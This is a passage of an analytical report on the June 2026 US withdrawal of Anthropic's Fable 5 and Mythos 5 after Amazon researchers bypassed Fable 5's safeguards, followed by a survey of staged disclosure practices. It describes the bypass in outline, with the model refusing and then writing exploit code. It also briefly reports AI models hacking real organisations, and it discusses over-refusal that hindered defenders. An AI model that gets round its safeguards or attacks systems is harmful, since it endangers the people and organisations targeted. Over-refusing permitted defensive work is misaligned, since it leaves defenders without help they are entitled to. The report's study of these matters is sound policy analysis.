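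*An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) is more careful than most coverage, but it shows how details change in the retelling. Kahn writes that the researchers interviewed 150 executives and surveyed 350 employees, which doesn't match the numbers in the report. Kahn also repeats their finding that AI tools bought from outside succeeded 67% of the time. According to the report, that is twice the rate for tools companies built themselves, so those succeeded about a third of the time. No mix of these two rates gives the 5% success rate implied by a 95% failure rate, so the researchers must have used "success" in at least two senses.

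They blamed the failures mainly on tools that don't learn or adapt to a company's way of working, not on weak models. Kahn points out that NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents and might benefit if people believe existing tools don't work, though Kahn saw no sign that this had affected the results.

On Tuesday, August 19, 2025, the Nasdaq fell 1.4%, Nvidia 3.5% and the software company Palantir 9.4%, as Fortune (2025) reported. The S&P 500 fell 0.7%. Many journalists named the MIT report as a cause, but Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, also cited a warning that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just given about an AI bubble. An event study can't separate the effects of two pieces of news that reach investors at the same time. Kahn notes that Altman was talking about start-ups that ordinary investors can't buy shares in.

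Earlier surveys are a reason to doubt that the report moved the market much. According to Kahn, the consultancy Capgemini had found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and the stock market hadn't reacted. If the 95% figure frightened investors, the 88% figure should have too. It seems more likely that investors were already nervous about high stock prices and that the report gave journalists a convenient explanation.

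The Nasdaq recovered quickly and reached a new record by early September, which suggests traders were only briefly nervous. The recovery doesn't test the report's finding, because share prices can rise while most companies' AI projects fail. A manager who cancelled a promising project because "95% fail" would have made a more lasting mistake than the traders did.

### Were investors simply early?

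One argument for the investors is that share prices should reflect possible futures, including some that never happen. If there was a one-in-ten chance in March 2026 that AI would ruin the security industry, the industry's shares should have fallen, and nine times out of ten they should have recovered afterwards. The recovery therefore doesn't show that investors overreacted, just as a false alarm doesn't show that a precaution was an overreaction.

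Some of the selling also looks like good foresight. Zscaler fell 32% in a day in May 2026 after a weak revenue forecast. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence blamed this partly on competition from larger companies and partly on its lack of a product for managing the identities of AI agents. An investor who sold Zscaler in March, expecting AI to change what customers wanted, was right. Software shares were still slightly down for the year in June, while the Nasdaq 100 was up 21%, so the wider worry about AI and software companies had persisted.

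This defence works better for the Mythos leak than for DeepSeek. A fall of one to three points is compatible with a small chance of a large loss. But Nvidia's 14-point abnormal fall would be fair only if investors had learned in one weekend that, for example, the company had a 28% chance of losing half its value. It's hard to see what they learned that would justify so large a change.

There have been too few cases to tell whether investors overreact to AI news in general. Suppose security shares fall 3 points compared with the market after each alarming story, half of this fall is overreaction, and the overreaction reverses within a week. The reversal is then 1.5 points. If unexplained movement is 1.3 points a day, it is about 2.9 points over five trading days (1.3 × √5), nearly twice the reversal. An analyst would need about 30 separate stories to have an 80% chance of detecting the reversal.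 If the reversal took two months, the analyst would need about 250. The falls of February, March and April 2026 don't count as three separate tests, because the same rally followed all of them.

A drop in security shares after a leak gives officials and company boards very weak confirmation that the danger is real. On March 27 the traders had read the same article as everyone else and had no test scores. They were trying to predict the profits of security companies, which can rise when hacking gets worse.

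## A government withdrawal on one report: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, apparently because of one research report that few people outside the companies and the government had read. Unlike investors in March, who had no way to check what Anthropic had written about Mythos, officials had ways to check the report, because one of the models was on public sale and the government has its own AI testing centre.

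Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers to block requests for help with hacking. It set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

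### From release to shutdown in four days

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking skills of all the leading models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

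Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the government then acted "reluctantly".

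At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide by about 10 p.m. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

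Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

### The case for the order

The government hasn't published its reasoning, but a case for the order can be put together from what officials said. It has four premises:

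1. The bypass was real.
2. It gave access to a capability that people couldn't get elsewhere.
3. Someone could do serious harm with it before Anthropic fixed it.
4. Suspending the models was the least costly response that would have been adequate.

Because the possible harm was so great, officials didn't need to be certain of all four premises. But the case requires all four to be true. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should think the whole case only 41% likely.

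### What the bypass exposed

The bypass was real but narrow. Fable 5 refused a request, then did much of the same work when the researchers approached it differently. Anthropic confirms that the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, was less forthcoming, mentioning "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but not the exploit code.

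Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic sent it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denies that the researchers bypassed anything, because they had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day. This is partly a dispute over the word "bypass", which is fair because Anthropic had set the safeguards to block such work and they failed to. Her stronger point is that the work was ordinary. The flaws were either already publicly catalogued or planted by the researchers, so the paper didn't show Fable 5 finding an unknown flaw in anyone's software.

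The premise about added capability is the weakest of the four. Anthropic later reported that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, and the eight it names include Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Someone who wanted this help could therefore have got it from several other models, both on the day of the order and after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

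Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result and gives no success rates, so the weaker models may have needed more attempts than Fable 5 did. But the claim is easy to check, and Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, either of which could have repeated the test. The Amazon researchers' paper already contained part of the comparison because it included a Claude Opus model.

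The comparison doesn't prove that the bypass was harmless. A task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to show whether the bypass also unlocked the skills that set Fable 5 apart. Anthropic says it didn't, and nothing in Moussouris's description of the paper suggests it did, but the same method might have worked on harder problems that the researchers never tried.

The paper gave officials a reason to look for a serious hole in Fable 5's safeguards, one that exposed its full hacking ability, but it was very weak evidence that such a hole existed. Testers find narrow bypasses in every model, so they would probably have found one in Fable 5 within days whether or not it had a serious hole. Suppose officials began with a 10% suspicion of a serious hole, and the chance of testers finding a narrow bypass that quickly was 90% with a serious hole and 80% without one. The paper should then have raised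 their suspicion only to about 11%. These figures are invented, but any similar ones give much the same answer.

Other tests of the safeguards were reassuring. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking them before the release, and that none found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. But this is the developer's summary of what its regulator's staff concluded, and it includes no figures.

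About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were well placed to judge what other models could do but couldn't judge the Amazon paper, which Moussouris writes that her fellow signatories hadn't read.

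Officials seem to have focused on what the model could do at its best. One told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and Sacks described the bypass as enabling the use of a cyberweapon. They were right about the underlying model, which Anthropic itself says is better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. But the bypass would have been dangerous only if it gave users access to those abilities, and nothing published shows that it did.

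### Time to fix it

The government acted within about a day of Jassy's call. Acting that fast makes sense if attackers are about to use a bypass and the developer can't close it in time. Anthropic had told officials that the bypass was minor, and if Sacks is right that Amodei refused to fix it, officials couldn't count on a quick repair. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Amodei might have avoided the order by offering a temporary filter that Friday.

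Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with a new classifier, which it trained during the two weeks of talks. The classifier blocks the method in the Amazon paper more than 99% of the time. Someone who kept trying might still get past it, but Anthropic says the few answers it misses aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

How much harm a bypass can do in two weeks depends on what it adds to the tools attackers already have. Everything in the Amazon paper added close to nothing, though two weeks would be a long time to leave a serious hole open. Anthropic also said that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to a harmful result. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the State Department and the White House, was more cautious. He told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that he didn't know whether the problem had needed a fix within half a day or whether there had been time for more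 discussion.

The government had time for one quick check, because it had set the only deadline itself. By the evening of June 12, Anthropic was saying publicly that other models could find the same flaws. Giving the same code to GPT-5.5 would have tested that claim, probably within hours, and the result would have borne directly on whether a recall would prevent anything.

### Were there cheaper responses?

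To be justified, suspending the models had to be better than any milder step, as well as doing nothing. One alternative was a crude, temporary filter that sent all security-related coding requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 already handed some sensitive requests to older models, so the basic mechanism existed. The filter would have annoyed programmers for a couple of weeks, but everyone else could have kept using the model. The government could also have given Anthropic a weekend instead of 90 minutes.

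Suspending Mythos 5 is even harder to justify on these grounds. Its users were trusted organisations that already had the abilities Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block, so a hole in those safeguards made no difference to them. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that controls of this kind might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff two weeks later, when he let Mythos 5 return.

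Some of this breadth came from the legal tool. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that without broader safety rules, the department may have had no option but one-off private orders. If so, officials had few formal ways to demand something narrower, though they could still have informally agreed on a temporary fix with Anthropic.

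### What officials may have known

The government also had worries unrelated to the Amazon paper. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The news site Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had got into Mythos, but Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their talks about the bypass.

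Unlike the bypass, these worries would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. But they justify cutting off particular organisations better than shutting out the public, unless officials had evidence that someone was copying the model through Fable 5. Officials may also have wanted more time to prepare. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one official wanted the model locked down until the government had secured its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That could have been a sensible reason to delay the launch, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection.

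Congress has had trouble finding out what the evidence was. In a June 18 letter, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order, and asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to respond (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks itself. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

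A review by other agencies might not have changed the decision, but it would have given someone a chance to ask whether GPT-5.5 could do the same thing. CAISI may have asked this and had a good answer, but outsiders can't tell. Most of the technical record comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales and preparing to list its shares. Even Moussouris, the main independent reader of the paper, got it from Anthropic.

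Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Kahn (2026) cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source complained that Anthropic had consulted Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. Other evidence also counts against a simple vendetta. The warning came from a company with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, and on June 26 OpenAI, after discussions with the administration, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Hostility may have made officials less willing to believe Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor, but it has no bearing on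 whether that claim was true.

The government did benefit from the episode. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of bypasses. Some of these promises extended work Anthropic was already doing with the government, so it's hard to say how many it would have made without an export control.

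Later evidence suggests that the officials' general fear was reasonable. Another letter from the U.S. House of Representatives describes Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 that three Claude models, one of them Mythos 5, had each hacked a real organisation. But nobody has publicly connected these incidents to the bypass, and they can't justify an order issued seven weeks before the disclosure.

On the public evidence, the order was an overreaction. Officials had good reason to demand an urgent investigation and a temporary filter, because the model was new and very capable, the warning came from a credible source, and they had little time. But they withdrew two models over help that people could get elsewhere. Secret evidence of foreign access or of a more serious bypass could change this judgement, and the government could settle the matter by publishing even a summary of any such evidence.

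### What the order cost

Anthropic's customers lost access for more than two weeks to Fable 5, a model the company described as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". They could still use Anthropic's other models, so they lost only Fable 5's advantage over the next best model. The argument that weaker models could find the same flaws also applies to defenders, who could use those models for routine work. The loss was greater for organisations using Mythos 5 on problems that no other model could handle. The first of these organisations waited two weeks to regain access, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access for others.

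Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it doesn't say how many. Even a small increase can outweigh the benefit when attacks are rare. If one coding request in 100,000 came from an attacker using this bypass, and the classifier blocked one harmless request in 200, it would block about 500 harmless requests for each attack. An attacker who was blocked could switch to another model.

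Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that other American developers now also feel pressure to block too much, to avoid a similar order. An August letter from five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) describes a case in which refusals hindered a defender. OpenAI models broke into another company's network during a test in July, and the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because leading American ones kept refusing to help. Models refused such requests before the June order, so the order can't be blamed for this case, but stricter filters would make such refusals more common.

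Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released a model the day after the shutdown and advertised that customers anywhere could download and run it. Z.ai must have built the model long before, so the order can have affected only when Z.ai released it and how it advertised it. The senators worry that customers will choose such models if they can't predict when the US government will shut off an American one.

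The order may also discourage people from reporting problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to talk to the government about vulnerabilities (Ma 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Outsiders who test their models might become less willing too. Amazon's report led to the recall of a product that Amazon had invested in, and some of its employees joked that the company had "snitched". Next time, a company in Amazon's position might tell only the developer, or not look very hard for problems.

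The threat of another order could also make companies more open. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't show new models to the government before release. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either. Companies might well share more models beforehand and still volunteer fewer small findings afterwards.

The senators asked how the administration would distinguish an isolated bypass from an unacceptable risk. The administration reportedly finished a framework for reviewing new models that same month but, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), declined to publish it. A researcher who finds a minor flaw in a model therefore still can't tell whether reporting it to the government will lead to a patch or a recall.

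## What staged disclosure is, and the case for and against it

Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached Anthropic first, then the White House and later a few outside experts, while the public got only conflicting summaries. Nobody seems to have planned this. In staged disclosure, whoever finds something dangerous plans who will learn about it, how much each audience will learn, and when. A typical plan has five steps.

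| Step | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Whoever can fix the problem | Everything the finder knows |
| Limited sharing | Defenders who can protect themselves or others | Enough to act on |
| Public notice | Everyone | That a problem exists and whom it affects |
| Summary evidence | Everyone | Enough to judge whether the claim is credible |
| Full detail | Everyone | The methods and data |

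Finders often merge or skip steps, and the hardest choice can be whom to tell first. For a software flaw, the obvious choice is the company that wrote the software, but a dangerous AI capability may have no obvious first recipient, because the people who need to prepare could be banks, hospitals or health ministries. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government coordinator that would collect reports from developers and researchers and pass the important ones to defenders before the public hears. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different audiences different information. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive evidence of dangerous capabilities, but only governments would learn how a developer trains its models. Developers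 would have to contribute reports to receive any.

Staged disclosure concerns information about a model, whereas staged release gradually gives more people access to the model itself. A developer can publish everything it knows about a model it never releases, or sell a model to everyone while withholding the details of a safeguard bypass. Staged disclosure also differs from secrecy, in which whoever finds the problem doesn't intend to tell the public anything, and from immediate full publication, which gives attackers and defenders the same details at the same time.

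### Deadlines for software makers

For decades, security researchers have used a form of staging called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the maker of flawed software privately and publish later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it (Google Project Zero, 2019). Otherwise it publishes at the deadline. In a trial announced in 2025, the team also publicly names the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw (Willis, 2025).

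The deadline prevents a company that would rather not pay for a fix from keeping a privately reported flaw secret forever. TechRadar's *Google Project Zero changes rules on revealing cyberattacks* quotes the team as saying that 97.7% of the flaws it reported were fixed within 90 days. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many makers would have fixed without the deadline. But when a maker misses the deadline, attackers may learn of a flaw that users can't yet patch.

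### The 2008 flaw in internet names

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names like example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. When a DNS server looks up a name, it accepts the first reply that carries the right identification number, one of 65,536. An attacker could send fake replies with guessed numbers, but if none matched, the server would store the genuine answer and not ask again, often for a day. Kaminsky realised that an attacker could avoid this wait by making the server look up one invented name after another, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. A single correct guess could then give the attacker control of the whole domain. *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008) reports that the attack took Kaminsky less than 10 seconds in testing.

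*Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), a case study from the coordination centre CERT, reports that CERT heard about the flaw on March 19, that a group of experts met at Microsoft on March 31, and that CERT then contacted about 150 software makers. They released patches together on July 8. The patches made each server also vary the port number it used for its questions, so an attacker had to guess two numbers instead of one. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he could explain the flaw at a conference in August.

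The details stayed secret for 13 days. On July 21 a researcher known as Halvar Flake posted a guess about the flaw, based on a few evenings of reading a beginner's guide to DNS, and called it "almost certainly wrong". TechNewsWorld's *Researcher Spills Beans on DNS Flaw Specs* reports that someone at Matasano Security, who knew the details, confirmed the guess within hours. Matasano soon removed the post and apologised. Attack tools were public two days later, and CERT had confirmed real attacks by July 30.

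The delay still helped. Among the home computers that Faber tracked, the share using a vulnerable server fell from 70% to 47% over the first weekend. In a separate sample of servers, 62% were vulnerable at the start, roughly half when the details leaked, and 25% a month after the patches. Faber concluded that the staging had worked, although the leak led to attacks before patching was complete. Clever people who see a public notice know there is something to look for, so whoever finds a flaw should plan for the details to come out early.

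### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over the journals. *Science* and *Nature* still held the papers back, CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports.

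The plan was to publish the papers without the methods and give the full details to authorised researchers, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes. But there was no system for sharing the details this way, and the journals agreed in principle to cut the papers only if the US government created one, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. There was still no system when the board met again in March 2012. By then a World Health Organization panel had backed full publication, MDedge reports. The board had also seen revised papers and unpublished data about the virus in the wild. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's. NIH, the US health agency that had funded both studies, explained that the information was directly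 useful for monitoring the virus. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

Sharing the methods only with authorised people requires a working channel, and a few months is too short to agree on who counts as authorised. Without such a channel, cutting the methods from publication keeps them from the people tracking the virus as well as from would-be terrorists. The reversal doesn't prove that the board was wrong in December, when it had less information.

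### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019. It at first released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, citing the risk of misuse, such as mass-produced fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Only the release was staged, since OpenAI had described the full model and its abilities in a paper at the start.

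Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others complained that they couldn't check claims about a model they couldn't run. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. It also reported that people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version released in August. OpenAI regarded the delay as useful time for research. It may have seen no strong evidence of misuse because its caution worked, because the model was never dangerous, or because it missed the misuse. The company had promised to review its approach after six months but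 hadn't said what result would show that waiting was worthwhile. A developer that stages a release needs to decide this beforehand, or it will learn very little from the delay.

### Proving that a document existed

A finder who withholds details is asking others to take the claim on trust. A cryptographic commitment helps a little, because it can later prove what the finder knew at the time. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, or fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the file produces an unrelated fingerprint. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its fingerprint.

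Suppose a researcher finds a flaw on March 1 and wants to keep it private until June.

1. The researcher writes a report, *m*, and generates a long random number, *r*.
2. The researcher publishes *c* = SHA-256(*r*, *m*), the fingerprint of the two together, on March 1.
3. In June the researcher publishes *r* and *m*.
4. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and check that it equals *c*.

The random number *r* prevents outsiders from identifying the flaw by guessing. Suppose an outsider had narrowed the flaw to 1,000 possibilities and could predict the report's wording. Without *r*, they could hash all 1,000 versions and see which one matched. If *r* has 256 binary digits, they would have to try about 10⁷⁷ values of *r* for each version.

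The researcher can't secretly change the report either. The easiest way to cheat would be to prepare two different reports with the same fingerprint before March 1, which would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

The match in June proves that the report existed by March 1, but not that it is true or that the researcher wrote it. A person could commit to ten contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true, so readers need to know how many commitments the person made. Until June, readers can't learn anything about the flaw from the fingerprint. Anthropic published commitments of this kind for some of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found.

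### Proving a claim without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof does more. It convinces people that a statement is true without showing them why.

In a classic example, a prover claims to know how to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, but doesn't want to reveal the colouring. The prover commits separately to each country's colour. A checker picks one border, the prover opens the commitments for the two countries on either side, and the checker confirms that the colours differ. The prover then swaps the colours at random (turning all the reds blue, for example), makes new commitments, and lets the checker pick again.

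The checker learns nothing useful, because the colours change every round. But if the prover has no valid colouring, at least one border is wrong each time. On a map with 20 borders, a cheat escapes detection in any one round at most 95% of the time. The chance of surviving 200 rounds is

0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035

or about one in 28,000.

In March 2026 Google's quantum computing group used a zero-knowledge proof to disclose a threat to elliptic curve cryptography, which Bitcoin and much of the internet rely on. In this kind of cryptography, everyone can see a user's public key, but only the user knows the matching private key. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. Nobody has built such a machine, but defenders need to know how large it would have to be. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and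 colleagues, 2026) estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a key in minutes. This was nearly 20 times fewer qubits than an earlier estimate.

The group normally publishes its quantum circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer would carry out. This time it withheld them because attackers might use them. But Babbush and Neven (2026) argue in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that an unsupported estimate could itself harm cryptocurrencies by destroying confidence in them. The group therefore proved that it had a circuit of a stated size for point addition, the calculation that takes up most of the attack.

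1. The group published a SHA-256 fingerprint of the secret circuit.
2. It generated about 9,000 test inputs from the circuit itself, so that it couldn't pick inputs that suited the circuit.
3. A public program simulated the circuit on every input, checked the answers and counted the qubits and the most expensive operations, called Toffoli gates.
4. Proof software produced a short proof that the program had run correctly on the secret circuit. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

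The tests can't show that the circuit always works. By the rule of three, a circuit that passes all 9,024 tests could still fail on up to about one in 3,000 inputs, but the attack can tolerate occasional errors. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have only about a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing every test, so preparing many bad circuits in the hope that one would pass wouldn't work.

The step from point addition to the whole attack relies on ordinary published reasoning. In Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, the attack takes 28 additions, each with about 197,000 extra gates for looking up stored values. Google's smaller circuit uses about 2.7 million gates per addition, which gives

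28 × (2.7 million + 0.197 million) ≈ 81 million

This is within the group's stated limit of 90 million. The estimates of minutes and physical qubits also depend on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof doesn't cover.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company forged a proof that passed Google's own check. The company found one bug in Google's program that let gates run without being counted, and another that let a circuit erase a qubit, which quantum circuits of this type can't do. The forged proof gave a Toffoli gate count of zero. Babbush and colleagues fixed the code in April, and the bugs didn't affect their scientific claims. But trusting the original proof meant trusting that the program had no such bugs.

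Zero-knowledge proofs also work only for claims that a computer can check. A developer could use one to show that it has a working attack on a particular program, but not that its model would help a novice make a weapon, because that depends on what people do in a laboratory.

### Do the details help attackers?

Holding back details makes sense only if they would help attackers, if defenders can manage without them, if the secret lasts long enough to matter, and if a partial account doesn't cause more alarm than a full one.

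The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds, including data hazards, which are specific details such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. The idea that something is possible can also be a hazard, and so can pointing out which known idea deserves attention. He calls these idea hazards and attention hazards. Staged disclosure usually withholds the dangerous data, but its public notice still spreads the idea and draws attention to it.

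The physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls faced a similar choice in 1940, when they calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and didn't publish the answer. Aaronson compares Google's decision to theirs in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*. But Google published its number and withheld only the method, while Frisch and Peierls kept their number secret because it, like Google's, was surprisingly small, and other countries would have learned from it that a bomb was practical.

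Details matter most when the rest of the attack is easy. Once the DNS details were public, anyone could download a tool and use it. Google's circuits are useless without a quantum computer that nobody has, and a group capable of building one could probably design its own circuits. Details can also help defenders. Trail of Bits found the bugs in Google's proof only because Google had published the simulator and good instructions, and fixing them made the proof more trustworthy.

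### Can defenders act without them?

Staged disclosure works best when people can apply a fix without understanding the problem. Administrators could install the DNS patch without knowing how Kaminsky's attack worked, and a bank can replace elliptic curve cryptography with post-quantum methods without seeing Google's circuits. In the bird flu case, however, the withheld details were the useful part, because they showed researchers which mutations to look for in wild birds.

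Even when a fix exists, someone has to decide that it is worth the trouble. Bejtlich (2008), writing to a security mailing list three days before the DNS leak, objected that people who advise management "cannot tell our executives 'trust Dan.'" These advisers had to weigh the drawbacks of an urgent change against the benefits, which they couldn't do without details. The same complaint applies to the December 2026 warnings about unpublished weaknesses in cryptography. Summary evidence is meant to solve this problem, and it largely did for Google's estimate, because defenders learned how large a machine to worry about.

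### Will the secret hold?

Three of the secrets described here came out sooner than their keepers wanted or soon after they announced them.

| What the finder withheld | How long until others had it |
|---|---|
| Details of the DNS flaw | 13 days |
| Google's elliptic curve circuits | About 2 months, in similar form |
| The full GPT-2 model | About 6 months, in similar form |

These cases give an exaggerated picture of how quickly withheld findings become known, because findings that stay secret attract little attention. But they show that outsiders can often rebuild what a finder withholds.

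In June 2026, Schrottenloher published circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and slightly fewer gates. Craig Gidney, who designed the withheld circuits, wasn't surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he explains that the group had already published the main technique in a paper on a different problem. He also argues that just knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it, and that withholding one attracts attention, which he thinks could multiply the number of people working on the problem by 100. If they were all equally likely to solve it and worked independently, a secret that would otherwise last ten years would last about five weeks.

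*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later open contest in which more than 100 outsiders, working with AI agents, improved circuits for point addition. By July 26, the best entry's number of qubits multiplied by its number of gates was 50% lower than that of Google's circuit. The contest used an easier version of the task, but a circuit adapted for the real attack still needed fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's.

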